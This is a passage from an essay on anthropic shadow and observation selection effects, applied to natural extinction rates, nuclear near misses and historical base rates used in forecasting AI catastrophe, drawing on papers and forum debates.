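Thomas replies that the net example works only because we assume the holes have nothing to do with the fish. If someone who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish in it, the net still couldn't catch small fish, but the size of its holes would show that there were none. He makes the same point about diet. If David goes looking for ten centenarians who eat Mediterranean food, he learns nothing from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100,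 he would learn a good deal. In both cases he ends up looking at ten people who could not have died of a heart attack, so that fact alone can't settle what he should believe.

To find out which version Jack's case resembles, Thomas moves in small steps from an example about an ordinary coin to one about a volcano. Jacob tosses a coin many times to measure its bias. His dog, Gemma, has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads, but she never barks. Her silence would suggest unusually few heads if Jacob hadn't already counted them. Given his count, the chance of her staying silent doesn't depend on the coin's bias, so he can ignore her silence.

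Next, Thomas imagines an observer on Mars, where life is in no danger. Jill, an nth-generation Martian, studies the Earth from there. She sees eruptions at a certain frequency, none of them fatal, but she would have been alive to observe a fatal one. A fatal eruption is like a bark, and she should estimate P from the frequency just as Jacob does.

Finally, Jill compares her evidence with Jack's. Both know the history of the Earth, the value of Q, and that both of them exist. Their evidence differs only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Given everything else they know, neither fact is more likely on one value of P than on another, so they should agree about the volcano. Defending the anthropic shadow would require saying that two people with the same evidence about the same eruptions should expect different things because one of them might not have been born.

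The step from the dog to Jill needs an assumption. Unlike barking, eruptions change how many people will ever live, which can matter under SSA. If Jill should match her confidence to the known chances before she knows who she is, then learning that she is Jill favours histories with fewer people, and so more fatal eruptions. Thomas answers this version of the Doomsday argument as he did in 2021, by saying that you should match known chances in ordinary situations, where you know who you are. A reader who rejects that reply gets a Doomsday effect, but it applies to Jill as well as Jack, even though no part of Earth's history is hidden from her.

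If an eruption would certainly be fatal, so that Q is zero, Jack can tell without looking that there have been none, because he is there. His best guess should be that P is close to zero, and it will probably be a slight underestimate, since P can't be lower than zero. But the same is true when we estimate the chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails a thousand times in a row. By this reasoning, Hut and Rees were entitled to cite the survival of the Earth after all. Cosmic ray collisions have amounted to a version of the accelerator experiment for billions of years, but there is no natural equivalent for superhuman AI.

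### Betting on survival

Toby Crisford's earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reached the same conclusion as Thomas, using a sky that changes colour instead of the dog. It also shows how treating survival as uninformative can lead to a bad decision. Suppose you play Russian roulette with one of two guns, picked at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and have to play again. If your survival were no evidence about which gun you have, you should be indifferent between keeping it and switching. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who plans to switch has about a one in 1,000 chance.

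Will Howard tried to turn this kind of example against Thomas in the comments on a 2024 forum post where Eli Rose shared Thomas's paper. In Howard's game, Jack draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and dies if he draws a red one. After some rounds, he can choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. Every Jack who gets that far has seen only green balls and so will think the jar is safe, even if it isn't. Howard thought Jack would do better to stick to his original estimate.

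He changed his mind after simulating the game, and a simple example shows why. Suppose the jar is equally likely to contain 20% or 2% red balls, and Jack survives ten draws. Before the game, his risk on a single draw was 11%, so if he ignored his survival he would take the fixed 10% risk instead. But a Jack with the safer jar is nearly eight times as likely to survive ten draws, and among all the Jacks who survive, another draw would kill only about 4%. A few of these survivors hold the dangerous jar and will be wrong to trust it.

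### The natural extinction rate

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses our survival so far to put an upper bound on the extinction risk from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones. It assumes a constant extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have only about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, a cautious figure for the age of *Homo sapiens*. Dating our species from older fossils, or using the history of the whole genus *Homo*, gives a tighter bound.

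| Track record | Yearly risk at which survival would be ten times less likely than if there were almost no risk | Yearly risk at which it would be a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These limits come from the evidence, and someone with a strong enough prior belief in a high rate could still keep that belief.

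Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then ask whether observation selection has made the limits too low. A species can't date its own fossils until it has developed science, and they treat developing science as reaching "observerhood". If that takes a very long time, every species that manages it will have a long history, however dangerous its world. They recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate given that the species becomes an observer before it dies out, and they try four models of how long it takes to become one.

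In the simplest model, a species becomes observers through a single lucky step that is equally likely in any year. The correction is small. Even if the step would usually take billions of years, the strictest limit from the 200,000-year record rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the weaker limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because the few species that become observers in a very dangerous world must do so quickly. If species typically died out after 1,000 years, those that became observers would have a history of about 1,000 years, and ours is 200 times as long.

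In one other model the chance of observerhood rises over time, and in another several steps must happen in order. Both give similar results unless they make an early arrival almost impossible. The last model makes it completely impossible, because observerhood always takes a fixed time. If that time is 200,000 years, every observer has a history at least that long, so under their correction the record rules out nothing.

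Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this model implausible. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had less than one chance in 200 million of lasting 200,000 years. Anyone who allows for that much luck should also allow for a species that develops science early, and observers would then be more likely to arise through early science than through such long survival. They add that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing can't have been very rigid.

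Thomas thinks that they didn't need to defend the limits in this way, because the correction should drop out in all four models, including the last. It takes for granted that humans became observers before dying out. But that is something we learned about the world, and it was much less likely to happen if the extinction rate was high. We also know that it has happened by now. The probability of everything we know is

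P(humans are still alive, and have become observers by now | μ) = F × e^(−μt)

where F is the chance that a species that has lasted t years has become an observer by then. For natural hazards, F doesn't depend on μ. It multiplies the likelihood of every extinction rate by the same number, and what remains is the simple formula from which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues started.

The difference is greatest in the fixed-time model. Under their correction, our history doesn't favour either a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 or one of 1 in 100 million, whereas under Thomas's formula it favours the lower risk by nearly 500 million to 1. Thomas is right about this if Jill is right about the volcano, because a Martian who watched humans survive for 200,000 years would not discard that observation on learning that humans need that long to develop science.

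The two papers hardly disagree in practice, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already concluded that any bias was probably minor. They also checked their limits against evidence that should be less affected by selection. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. They then looked at the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which Ćirković and colleagues call perhaps the single "almost-realized existential catastrophe". If our ancestors had survived Toba only by extraordinary luck, other species should have suffered badly. But most of our great ape relatives show no collapse in numbers around that time, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

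Such checks are a good way to study a deadly event because they estimate how bad it was from what happened to creatures that didn't have to survive for us to exist.

The limits matter for AI mainly as a point of comparison. Over 30 years, a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 adds up to about 0.2%, and a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 to about 0.003%. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction in that period at several per cent must therefore think that almost all of it comes from dangers our ancestors didn't face. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues believe that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, and they include artificial general intelligence among the risks that future technology could bring. They stress that 200,000 years of survival are no guarantee against new dangers.

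### Sterilised planets

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) give an extreme version of the argument for the shadow in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* They say the Earth's survival doesn't rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years, since our planet might just have been extremely lucky. They consider events such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

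"How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?" estimates how often cosmic catastrophes destroy or sterilize planets. To avoid relying on our survival, it uses the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. The paper infers with 95% confidence that the average time between catastrophes is at least 2.5 billion years.

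Thomas objects that Tegmark and Bostrom's method also leaves out the evidence of survival. Our region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years, and using that fact gives, at the same level of confidence, an average of at least 4.5 billion years between catastrophes. In trying to avoid a bias, they discarded information and got a weaker limit. Kent argues in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that for most catastrophes, a planet's age is unrelated to the rate of destruction. An asteroid, for example, can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet. His objection has less force against vacuum decay, which would also prevent later planets from forming. Tegmark and Bostrom themselves say that their limit does not generally cover disasters that only become possible with new technology.

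### Whether another planet changes the answer

Under Rose's post, the writer Scott Alexander asked whether Thomas was just using SIA without naming it. Trammell, another commenter, said no and gave an example. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, you think these are equally likely, and the world lasts at most two years, with one observer in each. You find yourself in the second year. Both SSA and SIA give a probability of 5/14, or about 36%, that the risk was 1/2. You would get the same answer if these were daily chances of rain and you had seen one dry day. If the shadow hid everything, the probability would have stayed at 50%. Jessica Taylor had already argued on LessWrong in 2023 that there is no shadow under SSA either.

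Lukas Finnveden pointed out that SIA and SSA agree here only because there is one planet. With two planets that share the same unknown risk, SIA still gives 35.7%, but SSA gives 38.5%. If the risk is higher, the other planet is more likely to have lost its observer, which leaves fewer people in the reference class and makes it less surprising to be you. The gap grows with more planets, though Finnveden says it would never be very large with an ordinary reference class.

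Trammell answered that this gap is a remnant of the Doomsday argument. SSA makes you more pessimistic than SIA before the first year ends, and surviving that year removes most, but not all, of the extra pessimism. Finnveden found this convincing and added that the gap disappears if each planet's risk is independent, and becomes negligible if the reference class contains enough people whose numbers don't depend on our survival. Both assumptions seem more realistic than two planets with one shared fate.

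Crisford found a choice of reference class that brings back the whole shadow. The example keeps Jack's eleven generations and single eruption, but now there are a great many planets with one person in each generation, and P is the same on all of them. Jack again starts with even odds between P being 1/2 and P being 1/11.

| Rule | Probability that P is 1/2 |
|---|---|
| SIA | 1.4% |
| SSA, reference class of everyone who ever lives on any of the planets | 11% |
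| SSA, reference class of people in the eleventh generation only | 80% |

In the last row, Jack compares himself only with people whose planets have survived exactly as long as his. With so many planets, there will be some such people on either theory, and under this rule it doesn't matter how few they are if P is 1/2. Survival is therefore no longer evidence, and only the 3.9 to 1 in favour of the higher rate remains. In the middle row, survival counts fully as evidence, and the result is higher than 1.4% only because the Doomsday argument has been added.

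The narrow class is hard to justify. Crisford asks how it would apply outside a toy model. It would have to include aliens at the "same" point in history as us, but that might mean 4.5 billion years into the life of a planet, 3.7 billion years into the history of life, or 100,000 years after the first language. Trammell doesn't think anyone has argued for such a class. Finnveden calls it wild and notes that Ćirković and colleagues never mention reference classes. They seem to have thought that the bias followed from survival alone. A defender of the shadow could still try to justify the class, but would first have to explain why Jack should think P is probably 1/2 when Jill, looking at the same Earth from a planet that was never at risk, could put it at about 1%.

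### What our record can't tell us

The objections don't refute a related claim. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), Ćirković argued that Earth's past can't show how important catastrophes are for life on habitable planets in general. This selection effect is real. In the example with a million planets of each type, half of all planets had the high eruption rate, but only about one in 280 of the planets where life lasted eleven generations did. Observers who assumed their planet was typical would be badly wrong about the others, but they would still be right about the planet whose future they have to forecast, their own.

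Some researchers still accept the shadow. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the time the Earth will stay habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave us millions of years. He worries more about what he calls anthropic fragility, the idea that some sterilising catastrophe is probably long overdue, so a surprisingly small human action, such as causing moderate warming, could set it off.

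If Thomas is right, the mistake is in the word "overdue". A theory on which the Earth should have been sterilised long ago made our survival very unlikely, so our survival should have lowered our confidence in it. The argument is stronger if the danger built up slowly and has only recently become serious. Our survival would then be weak evidence about the danger, but only because the danger has hardly had time to act, and a Martian would accept that ordinary reason too.

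Superhuman AI is an extreme case of a recent danger. A forecaster might lower her estimate of AI catastrophe from 17% to 5% because humanity has survived its other dangerous technologies. In doing so, she treats that survival as about four times as likely if such technologies are fairly safe as if they are not. The anthropic shadow gives her no reason to go back to 17%, but she has to show that the record supports a factor of four and that experience with other technologies is evidence about this one.

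## What nuclear near misses show when no war followed

The forum post *How good is humanity at coordination?* describes two camps that draw opposite lessons from the history of nuclear weapons. One looks at the many near misses and concludes that nobody should trust humans with extremely dangerous technology. The other points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and concludes that humans handle such technology well. According to the post, the disagreement mostly comes up because people in the second camp put the existential risk from AI at only 1% to 10%.

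### Incidents, lists and models

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American forces dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) states that B-59 was in a group of four submarines with authority to launch a nuclear attack without central command. In some accounts, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch. In others, Arkhipov only helped to calm Savitsky down, and the submarine never came close to firing. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) reports both versions without choosing between them.

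The other famous case is from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to confirm the attack, which would probably have set off a retaliatory strike. He didn't, and the alarm turned out to be false.

There are several lists of nuclear near misses. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from the London institute Chatham House, counts 13 between 1962 and 2002, four of them in October and November 1962. The causes include a faulty computer chip, a training tape that operators mistook for a real attack, and a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile. The report concludes that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use is higher than widely thought, but gives no figure.

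Baum and colleagues have a much longer list of 60 incidents, one of which is the Second World War itself. They sort them into 14 scenarios with two main branches. In one, a state faces a threat and deliberately strikes first. In the other, it wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack and "retaliates". The yearly rate of nuclear war is then

rate of war = (rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that a false belief leads to a launch)

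They decline to fill in the numbers because that would take too much guesswork. Experts don't even agree on how close the incidents came. Lewis and colleagues think several came very close, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais thinks none has come very close since 1945.

In 2008 the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly risk of a war between Russia and the United States growing out of a crisis like the Cuban one. By his count, events that could start such a crisis happen about 0.06 times a year, and a third of them lead to one. He had no data for the last two steps, from crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon and from there to full-scale war, so he assumed a probability of 10% to 50% for each. Multiplying the four numbers gives a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The 25-fold range comes entirely from the two steps that have never happened. The rate of 0.06 is also uncertain,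 because it is based on three events.

In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) estimated the expected probability of a nuclear war over 66 years of history at more than 50%, counting three routes to war (a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates). A steady risk of just over 1% a year would produce that figure. If he is right, the chance of avoiding nuclear war was roughly one in two, so the fact that no war occurred hardly needs a special explanation.

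### What twenty escapes are worth

Suppose that there have been n incidents, that each had the same unknown chance e of escalating into nuclear war, and that they were independent. The probability that none escalated is

P(no war | e) = (1 − e)^n

With 20 near misses, each with a probability e of leading to war, peace was certain if e = 0 and had a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%, if e = 0.1. The record therefore favours e = 0 over e = 0.1 by about 8 to 1. It is much weaker evidence against smaller risks, favouring e = 0 over e = 0.01 by only 1.2 to 1.

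A forecaster usually wants the risk per year, which is e multiplied by the yearly number of incidents, and here the length of the list turns out to matter surprisingly little. Suppose she starts with flat priors for both quantities, so that she finds every value of each equally plausible, and then learns that there were n incidents and no war in 80 years. Her average estimate of the yearly risk becomes

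(n + 1) / [(n + 2) × 80]

This is 0.6% with no incidents, 1.2% with 20, and still 1.2% with 60. Each further near miss is evidence that incidents are more common than she thought but less likely to escalate, and the two effects almost cancel. So the first camp is right that a history full of near misses is worse news than an uneventful one, but on these priors it at most doubles the estimate, and most of that increase comes from the first few incidents.

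The assumption that e is the same every time is plainly false. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, treat false alarms in a crisis separately from those in calm periods, because officers are more likely to believe an alarm when they already expect an attack. If nineteen incidents had no chance of causing war and one had a 50% chance, all twenty would still end in peace half the time, so the absence of war is poor evidence that the Cuban crisis was safe. The incidents are also not independent if the same training or the same fear of nuclear war helped prevent escalation each time.

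To learn more about e, you have to look at how each incident ended. Lewis and colleagues find that individuals often prevented escalation by departing from protocol. e is low if most officers would do the same but high if Petrov and Arkhipov were unusual, and you can't tell which is true from the number of incidents alone.

### How much a war would have hidden

So far the calculation has ignored observation selection. Baum and colleagues don't. Among their reasons for distrusting the historical frequency of nuclear war, they cite Ćirković and colleagues and say that selection points to a higher risk than the record suggests. Thomas's argument that survival is itself evidence removes the need for that correction. But suppose he is wrong, and that we should take the existence of observers for granted before we count the absence of war as evidence. Then we need Q, the chance that observers like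 us would still exist after a nuclear war:

P(no war | observers exist, e) = (1 − e)^n / [(1 − e)^n + Q × (1 − (1 − e)^n)]

For e = 0 this is 1, as before. For e = 0.1 and n = 20, it depends on Q.

| Survival chance (Q) | Odds favouring e = 0 over e = 0.1 | Probability of e = 0.1, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 8.2 to 1 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 7.5 to 1 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 to 1 | 18% |
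| 0.1 | 1.7 to 1 | 37% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The evidence disappears completely only if a war leaves no survivors. At Q = 0.9 almost all of it remains, because if e were 0.1, 87% of observers would have a nuclear war in their past. The absence of one in ours is therefore informative even for someone who accepts the anthropic shadow.

Where nuclear war belongs in this table depends on how many people it would kill, and estimates differ widely. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that a global nuclear war would cut the population by 95% through blast, infrastructure collapse and a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail. A reply to the LessWrong post *We live in the luckiest timeline* gives 25% as the worst case. A comment on *Nuclear weapons problem profile* puts the expected yearly toll, including climate effects, at about 14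 deaths per million people. If the chance of war is 0.1% a year, that implies an average war that kills 1.4% of humanity, though the average includes small wars.

Even the 95% figure leaves hundreds of millions of people alive. If Q is the chance that some observers remain, then Q is close to 1 on all these estimates, and selection has almost no effect. The 95% figure gives a low Q only if each history is weighted by its population. Q is then effectively 0.05, and the odds fall to 1.4 to 1.

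Some people would estimate even fewer observers after a nuclear war by counting only a particular kind. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Nuclear war anthropics* guesses that a war with a billion deaths would leave a tenth as many people interested in observation selection, since universities would be gone and the survivors would be busy. But it is hard to know how narrowly to define an observer. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* illustrates the problem with King George VI, who had five siblings. Nobody who knows that fact could exist, with exactly that knowledge, in a world where he had six. If that is enough for a selection effect, selection "explains" the number of the king's siblings as well as it explains the absence of war. The two cases seem to differ because a war changes the number of observers, whereas another royal baby leaves it roughly the same. But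 that is a reason to count all survivors, whatever their interests.

Another commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* accepts a more personal version. If your family has always run a shop in Washington, a likely target, you would probably never have been born if there had been a nuclear war. The commenter thinks the long peace should therefore reassure you less than it reassures somebody in New Zealand. The New Zealander can tell you what she has seen, but you should discount her report as you would a drug company's account of its own trials.

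The comparison with a drug company that hides its bad results fails because the New Zealander would have reported a war just as readily as a peace. She is in the position of Jill, the Martian observer, and you are in Jack's, so you should both infer the same odds from the same history.

### Whether so many escapes are suspicious

Another argument for a selection effect starts from the near misses themselves. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a 2021 podcast in which Julia Galef told Toby Ord that she would have given many of the near misses a 25% chance of ending in war. Together, those estimates made the absence of war so surprising that she began to doubt her ability to make them. Ord agreed that such estimates easily go wrong, and said that people have written very little about how to judge the probability of past events whose outcome we know. The post asks why neither of them mentioned selection.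 If most histories ended in war and we could look back only from those that didn't, the risks would look reasonable one at a time but far too high in total.

Some philosophers argue that the laws of physics suit life so well that God must have chosen them. Others reply that if there are many universes, life will find itself in one that suits it. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* applies that reply to the Cold War. It treats four incidents as coin tosses, which gives a 6.25% chance of getting through all of them, and then supposes for the sake of argument that the total risk of catastrophe before 2020 was 95%. If there are many worlds, some will be lucky every time, and most people will live in those, so we need not infer that deterrence is stable.

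On the essay's numbers, a war-free world has 20 times the population of a post-war one. Only 5% of worlds are war-free, but about 51% of people live in them, so our being in one would be unremarkable. If the total risk had been 5%, over 99% of people would live in war-free worlds, so the absence of war still favours the lower risk by about 2 to 1. The total population across all worlds would also be nearly ten times as large at the lower risk. Someone who uses SIA counts that too, which brings the odds in favour of the lower risk back to 19 to 1, the ratio of 95% to 5%.

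A reply to *Nuclear war anthropics* makes the simpler objection that a small miracle is a more likely explanation for survival than a large one. Here the small miracle is that the incidents were less dangerous than they looked. Suppose you are 90% confident that each of the 13 Chatham House cases had a 25% chance of ending in war, and 10% confident that each had only a 1% chance. The probability of avoiding war all 13 times is 2.4% on the first theory and 88% on the second. Your confidence in the first should therefore fall from 90% to about 20%, so Galef was right to doubt her own estimates. Accounting for the anthropic shadow barely changes this result, because if observers have a 90% chance of surviving a war (Q = 0.9), the likelihood ratio favoring the second theory only drops from 37 to 34.

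Experience in industry also suggests that long runs of near misses are normal. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* cites studies that found 50 to 100 near misses for every accident, and others that found 300, 600 or even 3,000. At one war per hundred near misses, the 59 in Baum and colleagues' list would pass without a war 55% of the time, and at one per 50, 30% of the time. The post acknowledges that such a record does not prove selection, but it also offers a guess that we know of only one nuclear near miss in ten. If there were 590, the chance of no war at the one-in-a-hundred rate would be 0.3%, but that would mainly be a reason to think the rate is wrong for nuclear weapons. Factory accidents and missile alarms have little in common, and a commenter who varied the assumptions got estimates from 0.21% to 63% for the chance of nuclear winter per century.

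Anders Sandberg, one of the authors of *Anthropic Shadow*, has looked for traces of selection in the dates of the incidents. He describes the work in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He begins without selection, by treating every yearly risk between 0 and 1 as equally likely and updating on each year of peace. He says this gives a risk of roughly 0.1% to 1% a year. (After 70 years, the method as he describes it has a median of 1% and a mean of 1.4%, so the top of his range is the better guide.)

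Sandberg then added a model in which the world moves at random between more and less dangerous states, one of which is a war that leaves no observers. Histories that come close to that state usually fall into it, so the surviving histories seem to move away from danger, and this effect is stronger the deadlier a war would be. If the effect were powerful, we should see few near misses at the height of the Cold War, when the arsenals were largest. Sandberg found roughly the opposite. He concluded that the selection effect is "relatively mild", and that correcting for it would probably not even double his estimate.

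Sandberg calls this a "very weak update", and it is weaker than it first appears. Suppose that incidents occur at random, that each escalates to war with probability e, and that a war leaves no survivors. The average number of incidents in surviving histories is then (1 − e) times what it would otherwise have been. If e is 0.1, survivors see nine-tenths as many incidents on average. Nobody could detect a reduction that small in a list of a few dozen events, particularly as larger arsenals on higher alert would produce more alarms anyway. Sandberg's test could reveal an anthropic shadow only if incidents at the peak had a large chance of escalating.

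By the same arithmetic, selection only removes near misses from the histories that people can look back on, so a long list of them need not be a sign of selection. You would expect a long list if incidents are frequent and seldom escalate. Sandberg agreed when Wiblin suggested that the final step must be very rare.

Even so, the peace is not strong evidence of safety. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight imagines someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months and then announces that the hobby is safe. His main mistake is to let a few months outweigh everything we know about chainsaws, rather than to overlook that he could only make the announcement if he had survived. Dynomight thinks that 62 years without nuclear war should modestly lower our estimate of the yearly risk. Those years favour a risk of 0.1% a year over one of 1% by only 1.75 to 1.

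### What does distort the record

Secrecy is a much more ordinary problem than the anthropic shadow, and probably a larger one. Conn (2016) warns in *Accidental Nuclear War* that a timeline of close calls drawn from declassified American events is likely to be very incomplete. Baum and colleagues also expect their list to cover the United States better than other countries, because the United States is relatively open and historians have studied it closely. Little is public about China or North Korea, and Lewis and colleagues caution against taking that as a sign of safety. If the missing incidents resemble the known ones, they would not much change the estimate of yearly risk, for the reason given above, but they would matter a great deal if governments hide the worst incidents.

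Accounts of known incidents can change as witnesses come forward. After the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, reports said the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, had authorised the assembly of 13 nuclear weapons for use against Syrian and Egyptian targets. According to later testimony, the defence minister proposed a demonstration at an unoccupied site, and Meir rejected it. Some writers also believed a Soviet submarine sent to the Bay of Bengal in 1971 had carried nuclear weapons, apparently because they misunderstood the term "nuclear submarine".

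Definitions of a near miss also vary. Lewis and colleagues leave out accidents with weapons, such as the 1980 explosion in Arkansas that threw a nine-megaton warhead out of its silo. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* counts it, and assumes a 50% chance that the warhead would detonate and a 100% chance that a detonation would have led to global catastrophe. The second assumption is very doubtful. Baum and colleagues treat an accidental detonation on a country's own soil as only the start of a path to war, since the country's leaders would still have to blame another state and decide to attack it.

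The systems have also changed. Hellman assumes a constant yearly risk for simplicity but acknowledges that the true risk has varied a good deal. Baum and colleagues expect technical faults to cause fewer false alarms as equipment improves, but a crisis can raise several kinds of risk at once. An average over 80 years may therefore not describe the risk in any single year, including the coming one.

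Finally, people tend to misread near misses even when they know all the facts. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but not from near misses, because they count near misses as successes. In one experiment, participants rated a project manager more highly when the manager's decisions led to a near miss than when they led to a failure, although only chance separated the two outcomes. In another, people who knew about earlier near misses felt safer and made riskier choices than people who didn't.

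Every escape is some evidence that e is low, so feeling somewhat safer is sometimes reasonable. It is a mistake when people already know that luck averted the disaster. If a guard stops the bombers because procedures require him to check, the incident shows that a safeguard worked. But in the 1962 case that Sandberg describes, a bear climbed a fence, a wrongly wired alarm sent bomber crews running to their planes, and somebody who realised the mistake drove a jeep out to block them. We can infer little from the planes staying on the ground about what would have happened if the driver had been slower.

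## Historical base rates and AI incidents in forecasts of AI catastrophe

Nuclear weapons are only one of the past dangers that forecasters compare with AI. To estimate the chance of something that has never happened, they often look for earlier cases that resemble it, count how many ended badly, and adjust from there. They call that frequency a base rate. The cases it comes from are the comparison class. (Forecasters usually say "reference class", but this has nothing to do with the observers from whom SSA treats you as drawn.)

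A comparison class could have an anthropic shadow if its worst outcome would have left nobody alive to count the cases. Most of the classes that forecasters use for AI don't meet this condition, because many people would have survived even the worst outcome.

### An exercise from 2023

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected comparison classes for superhuman AI, which he believed no one had attempted before. Five of the classes give a figure for human extinction within fifty years.

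| Comparison class | What he counted | Range of estimates | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Human extinctions (none) | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths, extrapolated to eight billion | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
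| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Estimated chance of extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

He gave the most weight to the species, then to the known extinction threats, and much less to the rest. The arithmetic mean of all five classes was about 4% and the geometric mean about 0.03%. These differ by a factor of more than a hundred because high estimates dominate an arithmetic mean, while very low estimates pull a geometric mean down as strongly as high ones pull it up. If the estimate from one class is 10% and the estimate from another is 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. Depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

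Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of the resources now available to humans an AI would control. He based his estimates on the share of land that humans have taken from other species, the share of assets that governments and corporations hold, how often major inventions transformed the world, and the amount of work that AI could automate. The estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with a mean of 16% to 26%. He was surprised that they were so much higher than those for extinction. However, they are not probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because they would also count an AI that ran a quarter of the economy on human instructions.

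### Whether the worst case would have removed the observers

About two-thirds of the genera of large animals died out after humans spread around the world. The losses were 62% to 80% in the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, and 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. We could be here to count these extinctions whether or not those animals survived, so observation selection does not bias the count.

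A different selection effect makes the base rate in this class look too high. A species that studies how intelligence affects other species is likely to be one that has affected them a great deal. Other great apes are also intelligent but, as far as Freitas-Groff knows, have not caused any extinctions. In some versions of the estimate, he therefore divided the human figure by the number of similar species or genera. Dividing 67% by the four genera of great apes gives about 17%, and dividing it by the 72 genera of primates gives 0.9%. Whether to divide depends on whether a superhuman AI would be more like a human or like an average primate. It would presumably be more like a human, at least in its ability to change its surroundings.

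Observation selection doesn't hide conquests either, because the conquerors survive, and usually some of the conquered do too. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples as a base rate, based on a forecast that 90% of minority languages will die out, but decided that this mostly measured absorption into other societies. When a defect in a consumer product such as a car kills someone, other people can still report it.

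Extinction by an earlier invention would have removed the observers. Freitas-Groff starts here from a prior called Beta(0.5, 0.5), a standard way to express ignorance about a probability, which has an average of 50%. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimate for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

His figures correspond to an n of about 7, 9 or 81, depending on what counts as a separate threatening invention, which gives estimates of 6.3%, 5% or 0.6% respectively. If the anthropic shadow made this evidence uninformative, he would have to return to an estimate of 50% for every new invention that looked threatening. By Thomas's argument, survival is also evidence, so he can keep the lower estimates.

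The estimate's weakness is its prior. Nine survivals divide the prior's average by ten, so 50% becomes 5%, but an equally weak prior with an average of 1% would give 0.1%. Freitas-Groff suggests treating his figure as something like an upper bound, because it ignores everything else we know.

He raises observation selection himself only for the class of known extinction threats. He writes that observers will tend to live where natural risks are low, and that this may make natural risks differ from recent human-made ones. This is a reason not to use the rate of asteroid impacts to estimate the danger from AI, but it doesn't mean that the rate is wrong for asteroids. He also notes that the problem does not much affect the human-made threats in the class, such as nuclear war and engineered viruses, because they are too recent.

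If he is wrong about that and every figure in the class is ten times too low, the arithmetic mean of all the classes would rise by less than 0.05 percentage points. The geometric mean would roughly double, from 0.03% to 0.07%, if the class had a third of the total weight. Either change is small compared with the gap between the two means.

### What forecasters have done since

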